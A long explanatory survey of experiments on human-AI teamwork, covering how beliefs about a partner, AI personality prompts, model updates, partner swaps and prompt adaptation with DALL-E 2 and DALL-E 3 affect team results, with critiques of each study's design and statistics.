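An AI partner behaves differently from a person and people usually recognise it, so this experiment varied both the partner's behaviour and participants' beliefs about what it was. After the task, 94.5% of participants with an AI partner believed it had been an AI, while 57.6% of those with a human partner believed it had been a person. Ju and Aral counted everyone at or above the middle of a seven-point scale as believing in an AI partner, so those counted as mistaking a person for an AI include people who were merely undecided.

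These mistakes let us look at behaviour and belief separately. The table sums the coefficients of Ju and Aral's regression for each of the four combinations. The values apply to the model's reference participant, so only the differences between rows matter.

| Actual partner | Believed partner | Messages sent | Task-oriented share | Text written by partner | Own text edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
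| Human | Human | 21.0 | 36.0% | 47.1% | 1,686 |
| Human | AI | 17.1 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,633 |
| AI | Human | 20.3 | 41.5% | 52.6% | 477 |
| AI | AI | 35.7 | 46.5% | 57.0% | 682 |

People made fewer text edits when their partner was actually an AI, whatever they believed. They sent more messages only when the partner was an AI and they believed it was one. On this evidence, belief alone changed little, since people with human partners worked in much the same way whether or not they suspected the partner was an AI.

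But researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, and the way people worked may have affected what they believed. A person who exchanges 36 messages with an AI has more chances to notice what it is than one who exchanges 20. The third row also includes only about 70 people. For a firm answer, researchers would need to control what people believe.

### AI partners with different personalities

The same experiment also randomised every AI's personality, using a prompt that set each of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to high or low. Participants had filled in a ten-item questionnaire on their own traits. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) analysed only the 1,258 people with an AI partner and their 7,266 advertisements.

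The AI's personality by itself affected ratings of the text, which rose with prompts for high extraversion and fell with prompts for high conscientiousness. The match between the AI's personality and the person's affected more of the ratings. Conscientious people produced better text and pictures with a conscientious AI, while extraverted people working with a conscientious AI did worse on text, pictures and likelihood of clicking. Ju and Aral found no simple rule that similar or opposite personalities work best.

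An average over all participants can hide a pattern like this, as it did in the first section's invented example, where the pattern depended on strategy rather than personality.

The largest match effect needs careful reading. Ju and Aral write that pairing extraverted people with conscientious AI reduced quality by 0.39 standard deviations, a little over half a point on the seven-point scale. In their model, the effect of the conscientious prompt on a person with extraversion score E is

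b(AI) + b(pair) × E

where E runs from 0 for the lowest possible score to 1 for the highest. The reported figure is b(pair), converted to standard deviations. It compares the prompt's effect on the most extraverted possible person with its effect on the least extraverted. For two people who score 0.3 and 0.7, the difference is 0.4 × 0.39, or about 0.16 standard deviations.

Each person also contributed several advertisements, and each advertisement received at least three ratings, so the ratings, like the GuessWhich games, are not independent. Ju and Aral don't say in the main text whether they grouped the ratings by person in their analysis. If they didn't, the p-values for the 25 combinations of human and AI traits are too small, even after their correction for testing so many.

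The prompts changed the AI's messages only slightly. Ju and Aral built an index of wording for each trait. For agreeableness, for example, they measured how often the AI asked permission. The high and low versions of each trait differed on its index by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations, less than the conventional threshold for a small effect. The AI's edits to the advertisements may have differed more than its chat did, in which case the indices understate how much the prompts changed its behaviour. Ju and Aral also had a language model label the chats. According to these labels, the AI in the three worst pairings questioned the person slightly less and took direction slightly more than it did with the opposite setting of the trait, which could explain some of the loss.

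People's opinions of the teamwork were less sensitive to the pairing than the advertisement ratings were. No pairing had a reliable effect on the 35-item teamwork questionnaire after correction for multiple tests. This is the opposite of the early Hanabi result, perhaps because the Hanabi players could compare two partners and these participants each had only one AI.

The practical benefit remains an estimate. Ju and Aral calculate that the worst pairing would reduce clicks by about 2.7%. They multiply its effect on overall quality by the link between text quality and clicks on X, which assumes that a loss of overall quality affects clicks as much as an equal loss of text quality. They also disclose that they cofounded a company that sells AI personalisation services.

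### A human expert presented as an AI

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) describes an experiment that changed what people believed about their partner. Teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings, with one teammate controlling left and right, one up and down, and one the speed. Ten teams had three ordinary participants. In another 12, two participants worked with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was actually an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. Researchers call this a *Wizard of Oz* design.

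The teams with Alice passed fewer rings over three sessions (p = 0.0001), although she was an expert and everyone else was new to the task. The difference was not significant in the first session but was clear in the second and third. Alice's teammates spoke less and pressed their controls far more often than participants in all-human teams. Their pupils were larger, which Qin and colleagues interpret as a sign of higher arousal, and they blinked more, which can indicate mental load or loss of attention.

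Ratings again did not match performance. After the first session, people rated Alice as less helpful and a weaker leader than all-human teams rated the person in the same role. By the third session, those differences were no longer detectable and trust in Alice had risen, but her teams still passed fewer rings.

Qin and colleagues attribute part of the result to the AI's limited ability to adapt to people and share their understanding of the task, but this can't be right as stated because Alice was a person. The more interesting explanation is that people steer and talk differently when they think their partner is a machine, and that this is enough to lower the team's score.

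### How closely Alice matched an ordinary teammate

This explanation requires that Alice played like the participants who had her role in all-human teams. Qin and colleagues checked how often she pressed her controls and found no significant difference (p = 0.74), overall or in any condition. But Alice controlled the speed, and the number of presses doesn't show how fast the spacecraft flew. Her teammates corrected their course more often and missed more of the smaller rings, as they would have if she had flown faster than a beginner would.

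The experimenter also used a desktop screen and keyboard, while participants wore virtual-reality headsets. She spoke less often than participants in the same role, though more often than her own teammates. She had trained to play consistently, so she may have adjusted less to her partners than a beginner would. In an all-human team, all three members could learn to adapt to each other, which might explain why the gap became clear only after the first session.

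Alice's teams also did worse in the trials where nobody could talk (p = 0.002). Neither the altered voice nor the amount of talking can have directly caused the difference in those trials, although impressions from the other trials may have lasted.

Teams were not randomly assigned to the two groups either, since the all-human teams took part in a first phase and the teams with Alice in a second. Qin and colleagues also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams, five because someone missed a session and eight because of technical problems, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. If less committed teams were more likely to miss sessions, the remaining all-human teams would be better than average.

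The statistics are also hard to reconcile. The test of the total number of rings gives F = 23.3, where a larger F means stronger evidence of a difference. Separate tests for large, medium and small rings give 0.6, 5.7 and 4.4. If teams that did well on one size also tended to do well on the others, the F for the total could not exceed the sum, about 10.7. That tendency is likely, because teams had to pass the large rings to reach the smaller ones. Either the separate tests use a different measure of performance or some of the figures are wrong.

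### Differences that come from beliefs

Qin and colleagues' experiment shows how a false positive could arise, but not that belief caused this one. In the notation of the first section, a person's strategy h depends on the partner's behaviour a and also on what the person believes, b. Two partners can then behave identically and still produce different team results:

Y(h(a, b₁), a) ≠ Y(h(a, b₂), a)

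Different team scores are therefore good evidence of different behaviour only in blind comparisons, such as the early Hanabi experiment. A comparison of two assistants is not blind if participants can see that one is newer or more expensive. They might check its answers less or ask it harder questions, and either could change the score.

A cleaner test of how beliefs about the partner affect a team would use one expert with the same keyboard, screen and altered voice for every team. The researchers would tell a random half of the teams that the expert was an AI and the other half that she was a person, and they would log her speed as well as her key presses. The expert should not know what each team had been told. Any reliable difference in score between the two halves would then be an effect of the label, though part of it could come from changes in the expert's play as she responded to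 the participants' reactions.

The table compares what changed in each experiment.

| Experiment | Partner's behaviour | Team outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues, Ignorant or Omit | Changed | No clear change | Changed: steals and each player's share of the points |
| Ju and Aral, human or AI partner | Changed, and usually the belief too | Changed: better text, worse pictures; no clear change on X | Changed: more messages, fewer text edits |
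| Ju and Aral, AI personality | Changed slightly | Changed, partly depending on the person | Slight change in how often the AI pushed back |
| Qin and colleagues, expert presented as AI | Same rate of key presses; less speech, speed not compared | Changed: fewer rings | Changed: more control actions, less talking |

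## Replacing or updating the partner after people have adapted

Someone who practises with an AI learns both the task and how to work with that particular AI. The team's score reflects both. If researchers then change the AI but not the task, the person's skill at the task still helps, but what they learned about the old AI may not.

Replacing the partner after people have adapted can reveal a difference between AI systems that practised teams' scores don't show. In the first section's invented example, strategy 1 earned 18 points with A and 10 with B, while strategy 2 earned 12 with A and 18 with B, so practised teams scored 18 with either one. But someone who has practised with A and suddenly gets B will score 10 at first, and someone who moves from B to A will score 12.

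A team's score may fall after its AI is replaced because people haven't yet learned to work with the new AI, or because the new AI is worse. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need a comparison group that has practised with the new AI all along. If that group scores 18 and the people who have just switched score 10, the 8-point difference comes from what the switchers haven't yet learned about the new AI.

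### Learning when an AI will fail

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) measured how well people can learn one AI's habits. The AI, nicknamed Vicki, answered questions about photographs by picking one of 1,000 possible answers. It was strong for its time, with 62.2% accuracy on a standard test where people reached 83.3%, but it had clear quirks. It often answered "2" when asked how many of something a picture showed, and when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole picture.

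The researchers set two tasks. In *failure prediction*, participants saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly. In *knowledge prediction*, they predicted Vicki's exact answer. Each participant saw 100 photographs, all paired with the same question, such as "What time is it?" After each of the first 50 photographs, some participants learned what Vicki had done. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

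Feedback raised accuracy from 62.7% to about 75.8% in failure prediction and from 21.3% to 51.1% in knowledge prediction. Participants had learned more than Vicki's most common answers, since always giving the most common answer to the question would have been right 31.4% of the time. Part of the gain came from learning the form of Vicki's answers, for instance that it typically gave a time of day such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. Showing participants Vicki's confidence, or the parts of the picture it relied on, did not significantly improve accuracy further.

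The groups were small, with each average coming from either 7 or 14 people, depending on which participant count is right. The paper reports 28 participants in this comparison, but two people per question, task and condition would make 56. Participants only made predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a team gains from this knowledge.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each person take part only once, because exposure to the AI, Vicki, would "leak over" into a second task. But they report from informal tests that people's skill at predicting one model carried over to another. So a person may rely heavily on what they know about an AI and still do just as well when a similar one replaces it, because that knowledge still applies.

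### A more accurate AI and a worse team

Knowing when an AI fails is most useful to someone who has to decide whether to follow its advice. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to that knowledge when developers update the AI. They give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so her trust is now misplaced.

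The workshop version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes a game that tests this. An AI called Marvin labels objects as defective or not, and the player either accepts the label or has the right answer computed. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing the answer earns nothing. The true labels are random, so players can't get better at judging the objects themselves. They can only get better at predicting when Marvin will fail, for example on objects that are both blue and square.

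Marvin, the AI partner, began with 80% accuracy. At that level, players who accepted every label would earn nothing on average. After 75 of the 150 objects, some players received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update introduced no new kinds of error. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, Marvin failed on objects that it had previously labelled correctly. The first group's results improved, but the second group did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when it failed.

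The payoffs help to explain this. Over 75 objects, a player who knew exactly when Marvin fails would earn $2.40 if Marvin were 80% accurate and $2.55 if it were 85% accurate. The update is worth at most 15 cents, which is less than the 16 cents a player loses by accepting one wrong label out of habit.

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves the old AI's correct answers. Let R₁(x) be 1 if the old AI is right on case x and 0 if it is wrong, and let R₂(x) be the same for the new AI. The *compatibility score* is

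C = Σ R₁(x) R₂(x) / Σ R₁(x)

This is the share of the old AI's correct answers that the new AI also gets right. The table compares two invented updates over 100 cases, using the payoffs from the game. The user has learned to accept the old AI's answer in exactly the 80 cases where it is right.

| | Old AI | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the 80 trusted cases | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Right in the other 20 cases | 0 | 5 | 17 |
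| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Compatibility with the old AI | | 80/80 = 1 | 68/80 = 0.85 |
| Earnings with the old habits | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.80 |
| Earnings after relearning | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

The two updates are equally accurate, and practised users earn the same with either. The results differ only just after the change. The size of the fall in earnings depends on the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. If that penalty were 4 cents, users would earn $2.24 at first with update 2 instead of $0.80.

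A high compatibility score doesn't guarantee a safe update. If the old and new AIs have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the score can't be lower than (p₁ + p₂ − 1)/p₁. For the doctor's AI, that minimum is 0.93/0.95, or about 0.98. But if a tenth of her patients are elderly and all the new AI's errors fall on them, it is wrong about one elderly patient in five. The effect on the team depends on whether the new errors fall where the person has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues' stricter definition calls an update *locally compatible* with a user if it keeps every correct answer in the cases where that user trusts the AI. Applying it requires knowing which cases each person trusts the AI on, which is hard with many users.

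The researchers also trained real classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, one type of classifier improved but had a compatibility score of only 0.40. By the formula above, a score that low is possible only if the old classifier was right in at most 62.5% of cases, assuming the new one was at least as accurate. This score may therefore not be typical of better systems. The other five scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.76.

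Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty to the usual training loss L:

L(total) = L + λ × D

D is the new model's loss on only those examples that the old model got right, and λ sets how much D counts. A higher λ preserves more of the old model's correct answers. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but further gains required giving up more.

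### Updates to language models

Researchers have since found the same problem in language models. They usually call an answer that was right before the update and wrong after it a *negative flip*. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that these flips were common in text classification, even after the slightest changes to training. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, which is 1 − C. For update 2 in the table, it is 15%. The paper found no universal signal for predicting which answers will flip, so developers can't easily warn users where to be careful.

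*MUSCLE* (2024) adds that an update can be disruptive even when it replaces one wrong answer with another. This makes sense if the user has learned the old mistakes. For example, someone who knows that Vicki says "2" when it can't count will disregard that answer, but may believe a new version that says "3".

These measures compare models but don't show what users do. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) comes closer, using chat logs from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, both long since replaced by newer models. By their last conversations with GPT-3.5, the users' wording had almost stopped changing. After the switch, it varied about as much as a typical new user's does at the start. The users had apparently begun to explore again, although each chose when to try GPT-4 and may have used it for new kinds of request. The study measured wording, so it can't show whether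 people got worse answers while they explored or whether exploring eventually helped them.

### Exchanging partners in Team Space Fortress

An update shows what one person loses when one AI changes. Researchers can also swap partners between teams to estimate how much of a result is due to each player and how much to the pairing. Li, Ni and colleagues did this in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, using Team Space Fortress, a game in which two players fly spaceships and try to destroy a fortress. One player, the bait, flies close to draw the fortress's fire. The fortress has to open its shield to shoot, which lets the other player, the shooter, hit it. The score is the number of times the team destroys the fortress per minute.

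All the players in the first experiment were people. Li and colleagues formed squads of two baits and two shooters and swapped partners halfway through. The scores below are invented.

| | Bait 1 | Bait 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Shooter 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Shooter 1 averages one point more than shooter 2, and the baits are equally good. If only individual skill mattered, shooter 1 would score 5 with either bait and shooter 2 would score 4. The actual scores are one point higher or lower, depending on who plays with whom. This one-point difference is the effect of the pairing, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

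*Individual adaptation in teamwork* (Li, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) reports that after the exchange of partners, better individual players did not always make better teams. Individual skill largely determined the scores in some squads, while in others the pairing mattered too. The players who adapted most tended to improve their team's results. The researchers measured adaptation by asking online workers to judge how similar the players' flight paths were. A companion study, *Team Synchronization and Individual Contributions in Coop-Space Fortress* (2020), measured how closely partners' actions matched in time and again found effects of both the individuals and the team.

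One exchange can't fully separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of practice. Suppose shooter 1 starts with bait 1 and shooter 2 starts with bait 2. In the table, these two teams score 11 points in total, and the new teams formed by the exchange score 7. The interaction is then identical to the change from the first half to the second, so tiredness could produce it even if all the pairs suited each other equally well. If scores fell after the exchange in some squads and rose in others, a general effect of time would be a poor explanation. A second exchange that restored the original pairs would also help.

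### One lasting partner or a new one every game

Li and colleagues then had people play 15 one-minute games with AI partners. One group kept the same AI throughout. Another group got an AI picked at random for each game, so they practised the game as much but had little chance to learn a partner's habits. A third group had an AI that adapted to them. Before each game, it estimated the person's style from the previous game and chose the style that had worked best with that one in games between AIs.

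The design is well suited to finding out how much people gain from knowing one partner. Li and colleagues conclude that people who played as shooters did better with a fixed partner than with random ones because they adapted to it. But they report no direct test of fixed against random partners. The adaptive AI's teams beat the random group by 42.3% overall (p = 0.008) and did not differ significantly from the fixed group (p = 0.122). Only 42 people played as shooters, or about 14 per group, and each person in the fixed group drew one AI for the whole session. In the table of games between AIs, the baits averaged between 3.5 and 5.9 points, so a few lucky draws could have raised the fixed group's average.

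In games 6 to 8, the adaptive AI's teams were clearly ahead of both other groups. Over games 9 to 14, people with other partners caught up, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that people can learn to compensate even for a poorly matched partner. Results up to game 8 alone would therefore have shown the adaptive AI to be better, while results from only the last games might have shown no difference. Among people who played as baits, the three groups' average scores over the last ten games did not differ significantly (p = 0.520).

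In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese (2022) also found that people keep adapting when their AI teammates change. Their experiment with 60 people combined measurements with participants' own accounts, and they argue that designers should treat human adaptation as a natural part of teamwork. Knowing that people adapt isn't enough to predict how long a team will take to recover or how much effort its members will need.

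The direction of a change can matter as well. In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023) varied how much influence an AI teammate had over the team's shared resources. They report that people's own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, while a gradual decrease in its influence could encourage them to improve. How people perform with a less influential AI thus depends partly on how much influence the AI had earlier.

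### Carry-over and the choice of design

This dependence on earlier experience is a carry-over effect, and it affects which comparisons between AIs researchers can trust. Researchers can give each person one AI, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did in GuessWhich, where each worker could play at most ten games. They can give each person several AIs and balance the order, as Siu and colleagues did in Hanabi. Or they can let people practise with one AI and then change it for some of them.

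The last design works best with four groups. The table uses the scores from the invented example and assumes that newcomers start with strategy 1.

| AI before and after the change | First contact | After practice | Just after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| A, then B | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| B, then B | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| B, then A | 10 | 18 | 12 |

Just after the change, people who have moved to B score 8 points lower than those who had B all along. People who have moved to A score 12, below the 18 that complete newcomers get with A, because the habit they learned with B interferes with their play. If researchers keep recording, they can also count how many games each group needs to get back to 18.

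With a balanced order, half the participants use A first and half use B first. This removes any general effect of practice. People did score higher in their second set of Hanabi games, for example, but each AI came second equally often. Balancing doesn't remove carry-over effects that differ between the AIs. Let A and B be the scores after practice, p the gain from general practice, k(A) the effect of earlier experience with A on the score with B, and k(B) the effect of earlier experience with B on the score with A. The groups then score:

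A first: A, then B + p + k(A)

B first: B, then A + p + k(B)

The difference between the two AIs' averages is

(A − B) + (k(B) − k(A)) / 2

General practice cancels out, but carry-over cancels out only if k(A) and k(B) are equal. In the table, they are −8 and −6. If researchers score people after they have practised with the first AI and again just after the change to the second, A averages (18 + 12)/2 = 15 and B averages (18 + 10)/2 = 14. A appears one point better even though practised users do equally well with both, and adding participants would not correct this.

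Researchers can check for unequal carry-over by adding up each group's two scores. The totals are 28 points for the group that started with A and 30 for the group that started with B, and the difference of 2 is k(B) − k(A). But this check compares different people, so it needs the large sample that balancing the order was supposed to avoid. Researchers can also use only the scores from before the change, which discards half their data, or give people more practice with the second AI before counting the results.

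The best design depends on the purpose. Giving each person one AI suits comparisons among newcomers, and also among practised users if the study lasts long enough. It avoids carry-over from other AIs in the experiment, but needs more people because differences between people add noise. Having each person use several AIs in a balanced order needs fewer people and lets them say which AI they prefer. A planned change of AI is best for measuring how much of a team's success depends on knowing a particular AI. It is also closest to what happens when a company updates an assistant that people already use.

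When a change of partner is planned, all groups should be told the same thing about their partner, since people may act differently just because they expect a new one. What they read beforehand can also change how they start. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people who had read documentation about an AI teammate overrode it more and left it on automatic less than other groups did. First-contact scores from people who have read release notes are therefore not quite comparable with scores from people who haven't.

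### When the AI adapts too

Everything so far assumes that the AI stays the same until researchers change it. If the AI also learns from the person, both partners change during the session, and this can make coordination worse. Suppose a person and an AI have to make the same salad but start on different recipes. Both notice the mismatch and switch to the other's recipe, so they still don't match. They would have matched if the AI had kept its original recipe.

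*NestRL* tested five existing designs for agents that adapt to their partners. The agents played a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each of which needs ingredients from both cooks. They succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that always made the same recipe, but between 35% and 56% of the time with partners that adapted to them.

Training two adaptive agents together doesn't solve this, because they can settle on private signals. Agents trained this way succeeded every time with their training partner and 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones. The paper's alternative is to train in stages:

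1. The researchers write simple agents that each stick to one recipe.
2. They train a second set of agents with these fixed partners. These agents learn to wait and see which recipe their partner has chosen.
3. They stop the second set from learning any further and train the final agent with them. It learns to choose first, because its partners wait.

The final agent succeeded 82% of the time with adaptive partners that were new to it. All five existing designs also improved, to between 68% and 92%, when the researchers trained them this way, so most of the benefit seems to come from the order of training. However, the paper cites a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

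Twenty-five people then played with the new agent and with PACE, one of the existing designs. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of attempts with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate rose over the five attempts in a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. The paper attributes the rise to the AI adapting to its partner, but the person was also getting to know the AI, and the success rate alone can't separate the two effects. Each person played with both agents, so playing with one could have affected how they did with the other.

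To separate what the AI learns about the person from what the person learns about the AI, researchers could replace the AI partway through with a fresh copy that has no record of the person. If the score fell, the team had been relying on what the AI had learned. Researchers could then compare these teams with people who had practised the game just as much with other AIs and were playing with a fresh copy for the first time. Any lead over that group would come from what the person had learned about this AI.

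## Image generation: separating the model's effect from the user's

A *replay analysis* runs the inputs people wrote for one AI system through another, to separate the system's effect from the user's. When a person's whole contribution is a piece of text, researchers can use it to find out how people do with an AI they haven't practised with, without having them try that AI.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) separated the model's effect from the user's for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, two OpenAI programs that draw pictures from written instructions, or *prompts*. People with DALL-E 3 got better results, and about half of the improvement came from how they wrote their prompts. Newer image models have replaced both, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

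### Copying a picture in ten attempts

The researchers recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023 and analysed data from 1,893 of them. Each participant got one of 15 target pictures, such as a woman in black gloves holding a shopping basket, and tried to reproduce it. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, of which the first ten counted. The best 20% earned an $8 bonus on top of the $4 base pay. The researchers assigned the models at random and didn't tell participants which one they had. A third group used DALL-E 3 with an extra step, described below.

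Neither model had any memory of earlier prompts. The researchers explained this to participants, but many people's second prompts still referred to their first, and scores dipped on the second attempt with both models, as Jahani and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint.

To score a picture, they used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists. If u is the list for the target and v the list for the participant's picture, the score is their *cosine similarity*:

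cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged the scores. Participants' averages ranged from 0.67 for the hardest target to 0.89 for the easiest.

DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users (95% interval 0.0104 to 0.0224). This is only about 0.19 standard deviations, but the sample was large enough to detect it. The lead also grew with practice, from about 0.013 on the first attempt to 0.022 on the tenth, according to a line fitted to all ten attempts.

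DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and this difference also widened over the attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. DALL-E 3 users may also have kept more of their previous prompt each time. One analysis in the preprint found this (p = 0.024), but another, which corrected for multiple tests, did not.

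### Replaying the prompts

The replay had three steps:

1. The researchers collected the prompts that DALL-E 2 users and DALL-E 3 users had written.
2. They ran each prompt ten times on DALL-E 2 and ten times on DALL-E 3. They included the model the person had used, because it might have changed in the months since the experiment.
3. They averaged the similarity scores for each of the four combinations of prompts and model.

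Let Q(p, m) be the average score when prompts by users of model p run on model m. The comparisons are then:

Model effect = Q(2, 3) − Q(2, 2) = 0.0084

Prompting effect = Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 3) = 0.0079

Total = Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = 0.0164

The model effect is what DALL-E 2 users would have gained from running the same prompts on DALL-E 3. The prompting effect is the further gain from using prompts written by people who had worked with DALL-E 3. Q(2, 3) cancels out when the two effects are added, which leaves the total gain. The published effects add up to 0.0163 rather than 0.0164, partly because of rounding and partly because each figure comes from a separate regression. The model effect accounts for 51% of the total (0.0084/0.0164) and the prompting effect for 48%.

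The paper gives p-values for the two parts but no intervals. Working back from p = 0.024 gives a 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.015 for the prompting effect. For the model effect (p < 10⁻⁸), the interval is no wider than about 0.0055 to 0.0113. The model estimate is more precise because it compares the same prompts on two models, so differences between people cancel out, whereas the prompting estimate compares two groups of people. About half is the best estimate of the prompts' share, but the true share could be under a tenth or well over half. The preprint also describes this replay as exploratory, which is another reason for caution about p = 0.024.

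The split depends somewhat on the measure. With DreamSim, an image-similarity measure designed to match human perception more closely, the model accounts for 54% and the prompts for 45%. With CLIP scores standardised for each picture and attempt, the model accounts for 43% and the prompts for 56%.

Splitting DALL-E 3's lead into model and prompting effects separately for each attempt would be a useful check. On the first attempt, nobody had seen the model's work yet, so the two groups' prompts should have been equally good and the prompting effect about zero. The prompting effect should then have grown as people learned. But DALL-E 3's fitted lead on the first attempt (0.013) is larger than the average model effect (0.0084). Either DALL-E 3 had an unusually large advantage with first prompts, or its group happened to contain slightly better prompt writers, in which case part of the "prompting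 effect" isn't adaptation. The fitted line is too uncertain to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the split depends on the reference model

The calculation above doesn't use the fourth combination, DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2. The table shows all four combinations as differences from DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
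|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users did not perform significantly better than those written by DALL-E 2 users when both were run on DALL-E 2 (p = 0.56). Jahani and colleagues conclude that richer prompts help only if the model can follow them.

This also means the split depends on the order of the changes. In the published split, the model changes first and the prompts second. If the prompts change first, they add 0.0020 and the model adds 0.0164 − 0.0020 = 0.0144. The prompts' share falls from 48% to 12%, and the model's rises from 51% to 88%.

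Both orders are valid. The new model alone adds 0.0084, the new prompts alone add 0.0020, and another 0.0060 appears only when the two are combined. The published order counts this 0.0060 as part of the prompts' effect, while the reverse order counts it as part of the model's. The published order suits a company that wants to know what it would lose if staff kept using old prompts after an upgrade. The reverse order shows what DALL-E 3 users would lose if they went back to DALL-E 2 but kept their prompts. Averaging the two orders attributes about 30% of the total improvement to the prompts.

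### A gap that grew because people adapted

In several of the games, people's adjustments may have reduced the difference in score between AI partners. Here, the two systems' scores differed, and users' adaptation widened the gap. A developer who compared the models on a fixed set of prompts from DALL-E 2 users would have measured a difference of 0.0084, about half of what users experienced.

Testing a new model on old prompts can miss even more of its improvement when people have stopped making certain requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) considers users who have learned that the old model handles a certain type of request badly. They almost never send such requests, so a sample of their prompts contains too few to show that a new model handles them much better. For example, someone whose image generator always misspells words may stop asking for posters. Even a live experiment can miss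 the improvement if the people who get the new model don't try posters again before it ends.

Jahani and colleagues' own theory points the other way. In their model, the quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the AI's capability, s the user's skill and x the effort the user puts into prompts. Each unit of effort costs k, and the user chooses the effort that maximises Q − kx:

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

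The researchers assume that k is close to zero, in which case people put in less effort when the AI is more capable. For example, with s = 1, k = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the user puts in 7.8 units of effort and reaches a quality of 0.98. With θ = 1, the user puts in only 4.6 units and reaches 0.99. The old level of effort would have produced 0.9996 with the better AI, so the user's lower effort cuts the improvement in quality from about 0.02 to 0.01. The preprint claims that effort rises with capability in this model, while the journal version says only that effort may change.

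The experiment and the formula describe two ways people can respond to a better AI. They can work less for a similar result, which narrows the gap between the AIs' results, or they can give the better AI more detailed input, which widens it. DALL-E 3 users wrote longer descriptions, apparently because the model could follow them.

The experiment compares people who learned on different models, rather than the same people before and after an upgrade. Someone who has used DALL-E 2 for a year might need more than ten attempts to start writing prompts like a DALL-E 3 user.

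### Designing logos

In mid-2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open-ended task. The 1,857 people in the analysis designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a family-owned brewery in Vermont. There was no target picture to compare the logos with, so a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged pairs of them. The researchers turned nearly 21 million of these judgements into a strength score β for each logo, using the *Bradley–Terry model*. In its usual form, the probability that logo i beats logo j is

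P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

Logos made by DALL-E 3 users scored 0.81 higher (95% interval 0.71 to 0.90). By this formula, a logo with that advantage wins about 69% of the time. The model effect estimated from the replay was 0.748 and the prompting effect was 0.058 (p = 0.10), or 93% and 7% of the total. The interval for the prompting effect reaches about 0.13, so the prompts probably accounted for no more than a sixth of the gain.

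Yet DALL-E 3 users' prompts were again about 25% longer. Prompt length alone would suggest that people adapted about equally in both tasks, and they may have. But the replay shows that adapting helped much less with the logos.

Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks, because precise description helps with a fixed target but matters less when many designs would do. This is plausible, but the scoring method also changed. They asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs of logos, and the raters often disagreed. A client might value details in a logo that the language model ignored.

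### Prompts rewritten without the user's knowledge

By default, the language model GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before DALL-E 3 generated an image. For the main DALL-E 3 group, the researchers added an instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. For the third group, they let GPT-4 rewrite the prompts. Neither group saw the added instruction or the rewritten prompts.

When copying a picture, the third group scored 0.0069 higher than DALL-E 2 users (p = 0.042). GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage (95% interval 40% to 76%). It often added details or changed the wording in ways that didn't suit an exact copy.

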